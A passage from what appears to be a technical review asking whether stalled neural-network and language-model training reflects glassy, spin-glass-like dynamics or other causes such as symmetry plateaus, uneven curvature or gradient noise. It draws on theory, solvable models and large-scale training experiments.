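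*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that giving the student more hidden units than the teacher leaves the height of the plateau unchanged but lengthens it in proportion to $K$. The plateau lengthens because dividing the output by $K$ makes the effective step smaller. Extra width can thus prolong a plateau even if it removes bad minima.

Similar plateaus occur when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* found that an equilibrium theory of unspecialised networks describes these plateaus well at small step sizes. In that theory, the network undergoes a first-order transition to specialised states at a critical training-set size. Biehl and Schlösser, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, traced such transitions and the plateaus of online learning to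 the same symmetry among hidden units. Near a first-order transition, the unspecialised state can itself be locally stable, so a plateau on a fixed training set may trap the network. Even then, there are only two kinds of state, unspecialised and specialised, and the system is not a glass.

Saturated units cause another kind of flatness. If the initial weights are too large, units with a hyperbolic tangent activation give outputs close to −1 or +1, where the activation hardly changes. At an input of 3, its slope is about a hundredth of the slope at zero. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* uses the term "jamming phase" for the resulting failure to learn, but this failure comes from vanishing slopes, which have little to do with the conflict between examples in the soft-sphere analogy.

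### One slow variable in a wide network

The networks of Saad and Solla have a few hidden units and unlimited data. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, treated the opposite case, with many units and a limited set of noisy examples. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),\qquad |w_i|=1,$$

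and it learns from $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, where $n/(md)$ stays fixed as the network grows. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which is exact here for a version of the model with Gaussian errors. The table describes training that starts with output weights $a_i$ of order one on data with a simple structure plus noise.

| Time | Output weights | Training error | Error on new examples |
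|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Stay of order 1 | Falls | Falls equally |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Grow, but stay far below $\sqrt m$ | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order $m$ and later | Reach order $\sqrt m$ | Falls to zero | Rises |

The network learns the structure early, but it needs output weights of order $\sqrt m$ to fit the noise. When the labels are pure noise, the weights grow roughly as $t/\sqrt m$, so they reach that size when $t$ is of order $m$. At a fixed ratio $n/(md)$, larger networks therefore overfit later. Montanari and Urbani also proved, for bounded activation functions, that the gap between the training and test errors stays small for times well below $m^{1/4}$. With 10,000 hidden units, and ignoring constants, the theorem covers times up to about 10, while the non-rigorous theory predicts overfitting at around 10,000.

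In the pure-noise case, when $t$ is of order $\sqrt m$, each hidden unit moves like a mixed spherical spin glass, and the units influence one another only through the size of the output weights. This glassy motion does not determine the learning time, because the training error hardly changes during this stage and falls later, as the output weights grow.

To isolate the role of the output weights, Montanari and Urbani fixed them at $\gamma\sqrt m$ and trained only the hidden units. Training stopped at a positive error when $\gamma$ was below a threshold and reached zero error when it was above. When the output weights were free to grow, the error at each moment was close to the final error for fixed weights of the same size. The hidden units may therefore be stuck at any moment, but the growing output weights keep changing their landscape until they can fit everything. If the output weights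 start large enough to avoid the wait, the network largely skips the stage in which it learns the structure, and it does worse on new examples.

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) studied networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The width grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, and the number of examples grows in proportion to $d^2$. The output depends on the weights $W$ only through the matrix $WW^\top$. The squared-error loss is convex in this matrix but not in $W$.

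A one-weight version shows two ways in which such a network can be slow. Let $w^2$ approach a target $a$ by gradient descent on $\tfrac14(w^2-a)^2$, so that

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(a-w^2)\,w .$$

When $a=1$ and the weight starts at $w=0.001$, it grows exponentially at first and takes about 7 units of time to become appreciable. When $a=0$, as for a hidden unit the network doesn't need, $w^2$ falls as $1/(2t)$ and the loss as $1/(16t^2)$. The decay follows a power law, even though the landscape has only one minimum, because the curvature vanishes at that minimum. Adding a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2w^2$ restores the curvature, so the weight decays exponentially at a rate $\lambda$.

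Martin and colleagues likewise included a penalty on large weights. They assumed that the dynamics settles into a steady state without aging, which gives equations for the end of training. Above a certain width, smaller than $d$, the network reaches the lowest loss that any positive semidefinite matrix could achieve. Narrower networks end at a higher loss, but this alone doesn't imply a glass, because they can represent fewer matrices and their best possible loss may also be higher. As a further check, they calculated the equilibrium of Langevin dynamics under similar simplifications. As the temperature goes to zero, this equilibrium concentrates on global minima and agrees with the steady-state equations.

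Martin and colleagues also worked out a separate aging solution, with its own effective temperature, for dynamics that never settles. Their results on convergence with a penalty rely instead on the steady-state assumption, which simulations support but nobody has proved.

### Is grokking a glass relaxation?

Zhang and colleagues view grokking's delayed generalisation as a glass relaxation. To support this view, they also compared the training path with the equilibrium states, which fill most of the weight space at a given training loss. On two arithmetic tasks, the equilibrium states at low loss generalised well to new examples, but the widely used optimiser AdamW first reached states that did not.

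When they held the length of the weight vector at 30, training stayed close to equilibrium and the delay largely disappeared, just as a liquid that cools slowly does not form a glass. They also built an optimiser, WanD, that adds noise and pushes the network away from loss values it has already visited. On modular addition, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with AdamW, but with almost no delay after fitting the training data.

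This evidence shows that the memorising network is far from equilibrium and approaches it slowly. Training on the quadratic bowl also starts far from the minimum and takes a long time to reach it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to very small gradients once the training loss is low, which can occur without a glass, and they left a quantitative comparison with structural glasses to later work. Chan and colleagues likewise point out that a map of entropy does not directly describe the dynamics.

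Weight decay, a penalty that AdamW applies to large weights, could cause the delay by itself. Consider a network that outputs $w_1w_2$ and must output 1, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The weights that fit the data form a smooth curve. Starting near $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, gradient descent reaches this curve in about 0.01 time units. After that, only the penalty moves the weights along the curve, and $w_1^2-w_2^2$ decays exactly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. For $\lambda=0.001$, this difference takes 2,300 time units to fall from 100 to 1. If short weight vectors also generalise better in a larger network, that network will fit its data quickly and generalise after a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$.

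The experiment with a fixed weight length is as consistent with this explanation as with a glass, because fixing the length removes its slow change. With WanD, the network generalised even though its weight vector grew to a length of about 175. This refutes the stronger claim that generalisation requires short weights, but it doesn't show what delays generalisation under AdamW.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes a random walk instead. While the network is memorising, the slope moves it a distance proportional to the number of steps. Once it fits the data, only batch noise moves it, and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the two distances are similar, the number of steps needed to generalise is the square of the number needed to memorise, which matches simulations where memorising took about a thousand steps and generalising about a million. But the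 distances need not be similar, and batch noise cannot explain every case, since Chan and colleagues observed grokking when every step used the full training set.

Others describe grokking as a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training transformers on addition modulo a prime $p$ and treating $p$ as the system size. The researchers measured how strongly the variation in the network's internal representation was concentrated in its five leading directions. This concentration rose with the fraction of the addition table used for training, more abruptly for larger primes. They used primes up to 397 and 50 random starts per setting, and computed a statistic of the concentration's distribution at each training fraction. The curves for different primes crossed near a fraction of 0.42. The variation between starts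 also grew with $p$, and a power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off.

These results favour a transition over a gradual change, although Bi and colleagues could not determine whether it is continuous or first-order. The results concern the end of training, so they do not explain why generalisation takes so long. If the transition is continuous, critical slowing down near it could lengthen this delay without a glass.

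### Measurements that separate the causes

Solvable models make it possible to check which measurements distinguish a glass from other slow systems, and dependence on the waiting time is not enough. In the bowl with curvatures $k^{-3/2}$, the squared distance that the weights move in a time $t$ much shorter than the waiting time $t_w$ is proportional to $t^2t_w^{-5/3}$. The time needed to move a fixed distance therefore grows as $t_w^{5/6}$, so a system ten times as old takes about seven times as long, even though it has a single minimum and no noise.

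The response to a small push is more informative. Suppose a weak constant force starts acting on every weight at time $t_w$, which is equivalent to adding a small linear term to the loss. In a quadratic bowl, the equations of motion are linear, so the extra displacement depends only on how long the force has acted, not on the system's age.

In the pure 3-spin model at temperature 0.5, the displacement per unit force first levels off at $(1-q)/T\approx0.72$. It then doubles to about 1.44 as the system leaves its plateau, after a time proportional to its age. The spherical model with $p=2$ also ages, but it has only two opposite minima. Its factor $x$, which measures the slow part of the response, is zero, so the displacement levels off at 1 and does not rise again. Measuring both displacement and response can distinguish these three kinds of slowness. Theorists can calculate both from the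 same dynamical equations, and Lang and colleagues note that closely related equations appear in models of neural networks.

The number of downhill directions is a better test for plateaus. At Saad and Solla's symmetric state, the Hessian of the average loss has $(K-1)^2$ negative eigenvalues regardless of the number of inputs, so a network with three hidden units has four. In a glass that is still descending, downhill directions are a small, fixed share of all directions, so their number doubles when the system doubles in size.

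Changing the initial weights can also shorten slow phases of training. For $K=3$ and $\eta=0.1$, making the initial differences between hidden units ten times as large shortens the plateau by about 500 units of time. In Montanari and Urbani's network, starting with larger output weights removes the long wait before the network fits the noise. In the pure 3-spin model, by contrast, a better starting point from above the transition temperature does not lower the final energy.

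## Why the training of a large network stalls

Measuring the response to a small push would help distinguish a glass from other slow systems, but no one has reported doing this while training a large language model. Engineers usually change something about the run and watch the loss. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct token. A drop of 0.01 in the loss therefore means this probability typically rises by about 1 percent.

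### What each cause predicts

The table shows what to expect, based on the theories, when one aspect of a training run changes and the rest stay the same. Time is measured in training steps.

| Cause of the stall | Wider network | New random seed | Lower learning rate | Larger batch | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping in a glassy landscape | Helps only if it removes the traps | Different weights, but nearly the same loss in a large network | Small quick drop, then slower progress | Small quick drop | Gains keep shrinking |
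| Too few parameters for the data | Lower loss | Nearly the same loss | No gain beyond the noise | No gain beyond the noise | Loss levels off at a floor |
| Plateau from symmetry | Plateau may last longer | Same height, different length | Longer plateau | Little change | Sudden drop |
| Uneven curvature | Depends on how the curvatures change | Nearly the same curve | Slower progress | Little change, but may permit larger steps | Gains follow a power law |
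| Gradient noise at a fixed learning rate | Little change | Same average loss | Quick drop, roughly in proportion | Quick drop, roughly in proportion | No gain |

The entries for gradient noise follow from a short calculation. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, let $w$ be the distance from the minimum, $\eta$ the learning rate (the step size), $B$ the batch size and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the slope from a single example. Each step changes $w$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)w-\eta\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2/B$. The fluctuations stop growing when the pull towards the minimum balances the noise, and the average excess loss is then

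$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\langle w^2\rangle=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B(2-\eta\lambda)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}.$$

Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size therefore halves the excess loss. For small steps, the excess doesn't depend on the curvature, so steep and gentle directions with equal noise contribute equally. Heat has the same property, which physicists call equipartition. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives it for a simplified model of language-model training.

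A glass and a landscape with uneven curvature have similar entries in most columns, so the loss alone cannot separate them.

### A stalled run, as an illustration

Suppose a language model with a billion weights has trained at a constant learning rate and its loss has settled at 2.60. (The numbers are invented.) Over the next 20 billion tokens, a copy that keeps the same rate stays at 2.60. A copy with half the rate falls to 2.56, one with four times the batch size falls to 2.54, and one whose rate decays smoothly to zero reaches 2.52. These values fit a noise contribution of 0.08 to the original loss, proportional to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$. If the stall were a symmetry plateau, it would have lasted longer at the lower rate.

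Two more runs with new seeds, with the learning rate lowered to zero in the same way, end at losses of 2.513 and 2.528. Traps of very different depths would have given a wider spread. Doubling the number of weights gives a loss of 2.47, and training the original model on four times as many tokens gives 2.46, so model size and training length both still limit the loss.

To separate these two limits, one can borrow a formula that Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, fitted to training at a constant rate. For $p$ weights and $t$ tokens,

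$$L(t,p)=L_0+a\,t^{-\mu}+b\,p^{-\nu}.$$

If both exponents were 0.3, the time term would be about 0.18 and the size term about 0.27. This model's loss would then stay above about 2.34 however long it trained. The time term could come from uneven curvature, slow descent in a glass, or having seen too few examples, and we cannot tell which from the loss.

### Spread across seeds and gains with size

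Real runs that differ only in their random seed also end at similar losses. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 in their final loss. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights differed and 0.0072 when only the order of the data did. Fixing the initial weights thus removed little of the spread, whereas it should have removed most of it if the basin containing those weights determined the final loss. These estimates are rough because each case had only five runs.

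*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy, and the loss spiked in both. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports very little variation over five seeds at 111 million weights, except at the highest constant learning rates, where some runs did not recover from loss spikes. These failures seem to have been caused by steps that were too large rather than by traps.

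Test scores are a poor substitute for the loss here. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on standard tests varied greatly across eight random seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, while perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable.

A narrow spread does not rule out a glass either. In the simulations of Choromanska and colleagues, large spin glasses also ended at nearly the same energy from every start. Comparing predictions is more informative. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, models with different seeds ended up agreeing only moderately on individual answers, even when their accuracies were similar. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of different runs first converge, then move apart, and later slowly converge again, faster in larger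 models and not at all in small ones. We would expect this trend if only small networks were glassy, but small networks may also disagree because they cannot fit all the examples and each run compromises differently.

Gains with size are remarkably regular. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on images and chess games, choosing the length of each run to make the best use of the available computing. For each curve they subtracted $L_0$, divided by the final value, and plotted the result against the fraction $x$ of training completed. With the formula above, this gives

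$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{\nu}{\mu},$$

which does not depend on the size of the model. When the learning rate fell to zero, the measured curves for different sizes agreed more closely than repeated runs of one model, for up to the last half of training. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found the same regularity in a family of practical language models, and *Abra* (2026) found it in models that generate images.

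This regularity makes it unlikely that runs get stuck at unpredictable points, but it does not rule out glassy dynamics, because the energy per spin of a p-spin glass also follows the same curve at every large size. The common curve is more useful for finding faults. In *Scaling with Collapse*, departures from it revealed numerical errors in large runs. Such errors can raise the loss whatever the landscape looks like.

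### Learning-rate decay and annealing

Many language models now train at a constant learning rate for most of the run and lower it at the end. The loss falls slowly at first, then sharply as the rate is lowered. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested models that generate text by gradually removing noise and found that lowering the rate reduced the loss by about 2.45 percent across the settings tested.

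*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop by picturing the loss as a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides while moving quickly along the river. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the floor, which reveals progress that the bouncing had hidden. To test this, Wen and colleagues measured the loss on the straight line between two saved copies of the weights. The loss fell and then rose between copies from the constant-rate phase, as it would across a valley, and fell steadily between copies from the decay phase. Neither line crossed a barrier.

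Averaging saved copies of the network is a stronger test. If $K$ copies fluctuate independently around the same valley floor, their average has $1/K$ of the excess loss from noise. If noise had carried the copies over barriers into separate basins, their average would usually lie between the basins, where the loss is high.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this idea to a model with 13 billion weights, 1.3 billion of them active for each token. After 1.4 trillion tokens, the run split into two branches, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate, and each trained on another 250 billion tokens. Averages of copies from the constant-rate branch at first scored higher on standard tests than the falling-rate branch, and later scored about the same.

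NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the same effect in a model with 121 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, averaging raised the mean score on 12 tests by 2 to 4 points. This advantage almost disappeared during the last 5 trillion tokens, when the learning rate fell a hundredfold, so averaging and lowering the rate seem to remove mostly the same noise.

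Simulated annealing, by contrast, works by helping the search cross barriers. Averaging the weights does not move them across any barrier, yet it can match the gain from lowering the learning rate. Most of that gain therefore probably comes from reducing noise within a single valley. The high learning rate early in training may still influence which valley the weights enter, but these experiments do not test that.

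Theory also shows that lowering the learning rate can help even when the landscape is not rough. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) used a bound for convex losses, which have no traps, to find the best rates. According to *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026), the bound implies that a rate falling throughout training should start about twice as high as one that falls only in the last fifth. This agreed with the rates that worked best for Llama-type language models. But if lowering the rate did not reduce the loss, that would not prove that the network is trapped. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) notes that plain stochastic gradient descent does best at a constant rate when the noise vanishes at the minimum.

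The learning rate also affects the shape of the valley. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, estimated curvature by finding how large a training step can be before the loss rises. They found that curvature increases during training in models with up to 7 billion weights. In smaller models, where they could follow the whole schedule, curvature rose again when the learning rate fell. The fixed bowl in the noise calculation is therefore only a local approximation.

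The learning rate can also be so high that noise alone does not explain the loss. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, estimated the largest stable rate from a quadratic approximation to the loss. At a peak rate of 0.04, training ran at about ten times this limit and ended at a higher loss. They also found that very large batches worsen the result when the total number of tokens is fixed, presumably because training then takes fewer steps. A fair test of noise should therefore keep the number of steps the same.

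### Curvature in large models

The Hessian of a trained network usually has most of its eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones, as one would expect from very uneven curvature. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) traces this pattern to a nearby setting with more symmetry, in which many eigenvalues are exactly equal.

Cai and colleagues looked for negative eigenvalues of the Hessian at more than 3,000 points in over 100 language-model runs, with between 43 million and 787 million weights. They rescaled the Hessian to account for the different step sizes that the optimiser AdamW gives each weight. They also avoided a bias in earlier methods, which measured the Hessian on one batch at a time. If one batch has curvatures of 1 and −1 in two directions, and another has −1 and 1, each batch has a negative eigenvalue even though the average curvature is zero in both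 directions.

Even without this bias, negative curvature persisted throughout training. After the first phase, its largest magnitude was less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature. The networks had therefore not settled into strict local minima, but this does not exclude a slowly descending glass. In the 3-spin model, the corresponding ratio at a typical stationary point is

$$\frac{2\sqrt3+3e}{2\sqrt3-3e},$$

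where $e$ is the energy per spin. At $e=-1.0$ the ratio is 0.07, although the model is still well above the threshold where its descent stops. Counting the negative eigenvalues at several model sizes would be more informative, but no one has reported such a count for a large language model.

The sign of the lowest eigenvalue may be enough to identify a symmetry plateau. In one task from *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), the lowest eigenvalue was about −0.005 during a plateau, while the highest was about 2.8. The lowest became slightly positive after the network had learned the task. The way off the plateau was therefore a very gentle slope, which a network could easily take a long time to follow.

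Results for the largest model measured so far, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion weights, are harder to interpret. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found large negative Hessian eigenvalues, but they used only ten iterations of their numerical method and short passages from Wikipedia. They called the result only indicative because they did not know the model's training data. A direction that lowers the loss on the Wikipedia passages might raise it on the original data.

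### Paths between separately trained networks

Low-loss paths between trained networks are evidence against a glassy loss landscape only if the networks were trained independently. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that two large image classifiers in an early experiment had both started from the same trained model.

Newer tests avoid this problem. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joined pairs of small transformers that had learned addition modulo 97 from different seeds. Along the path between each pair, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85 percent, and ten repetitions gave similar results. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search for such paths to networks that generate data and networks that learn by comparing examples.

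Freeman and Bruna found that the straight line between two such networks usually crosses a barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the barrier often disappears once the networks are aligned to account for symmetries, such as swapping hidden neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this alignment to further symmetries of transformers. A barrier can therefore arise because two networks have the same neurons in a different order.

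No one appears to have found a low-loss path between two separately trained language models with billions of weights. The averaging experiments come closest at that size, but they compare copies from a single run.

### One pass through the data

A language model typically sees most of its training text about once and never fits it exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-type models with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If the figure also held for Nemotron 3 Super, its weights could store about 434 billion bits, or less than 0.02 bits per token of its training data. At a loss of 2 nats, each token still carries about 2.9 bits of unpredictable information. By the standard of exact fitting, such a model is far into the underparametrised regime, where small networks age.

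A network can be unable to fit every example without having a glassy loss landscape. A linear neuron with 100 weights cannot fit 10,000 noisy examples, yet its squared loss has a single minimum. In text, many words could follow "she opened the", so even the best possible predictor would have a positive loss. The steady gains from larger models show that smaller ones fall short of the best possible predictor, but the cause could be a limit on what the smaller models can represent.

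Training on new text also changes the comparison with a spin glass. The small networks that aged were trained repeatedly on the same examples, so those examples acted as quenched disorder. In a single pass, each batch is new, so its accidental features do not keep constraining the weights. The average loss over all possible text remains fixed, and its landscape can still have bad minima, as it does for the student networks of Huang and colleagues. A single pass therefore removes one source of glassiness but does not rule out others.

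To settle the matter, researchers could repeat the small-network studies' aging tests on language models of several sizes, keeping the ratio of tokens to weights fixed. No one has reported this test at scale.

### Low-precision weights

Spin-glass theory most clearly predicts stalled training when weights are binary, and some language models now use binary weights or the three values −1, 0 and 1. According to *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), the standard method keeps a hidden real number behind every binary weight, as Baldassi and colleagues did in their committee machine. If a hidden weight is 0.01 and each step lowers it by 0.0001, the binary weight flips after about a hundred steps. The flip reflects evidence from many batches, whereas a simple local search accepts or rejects each flip based on its immediate effect.

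With the optimiser's records included, this method needs 97 bits per weight during training, although the finished network needs only one. A model with 100 million weights therefore takes up about 1.2 gigabytes during training and 12.5 megabytes when finished. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* replaces the hidden number with a remainder of 2 to 8 bits that carries forward the part of each update too small to cause a flip. Training may therefore depend on storing small updates, for which a few bits can be enough. The SBPI algorithm for the binary perceptron also gives each weight only a few hidden states.

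Hidden weights do not remove the isolated solutions of the binary perceptron. But the theorem about isolation applies only to weights that satisfy every example, and a language model does not need to satisfy every example. It therefore does not imply that a language model with binary weights will stall at a high average loss.

Results from large models with three-valued weights are encouraging, but it is hard to tell from them exactly how much the restriction hurts performance. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes BitNet b1.58, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens, as competitive with full-precision models. All its linear layers use three-valued weights. However, a model can have competitive test scores and still have a higher loss. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, but only for models with about 60,000 weights.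 With more training, transformers made up the performance lost to three-valued weights, while recurrent networks did not. The transformers kept 11 to 22 percent of their weights at full precision, which may explain part of the difference.

Nemotron 3 Super was trained with most of its matrix calculations in a 4-bit format. After 19 trillion tokens, its developers switched a copy to 8 bits and continued training it to a total of 20.6 trillion. The loss fell but test scores did not improve, so the lower precision had raised the loss somewhat without visibly affecting performance on the tasks tested.

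The 4-bit format can also make the landscape look flatter than it is. By the end of training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7 percent of the weights. In a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training after a trillion tokens, and switching to 16 bits brought the number back to normal. Rounding had turned small gradients into zeros. It therefore makes sense to recompute the gradients at higher precision before concluding that a low-precision run is glassy. No one has reported whether the weights of a large binary or three-valued language model age.
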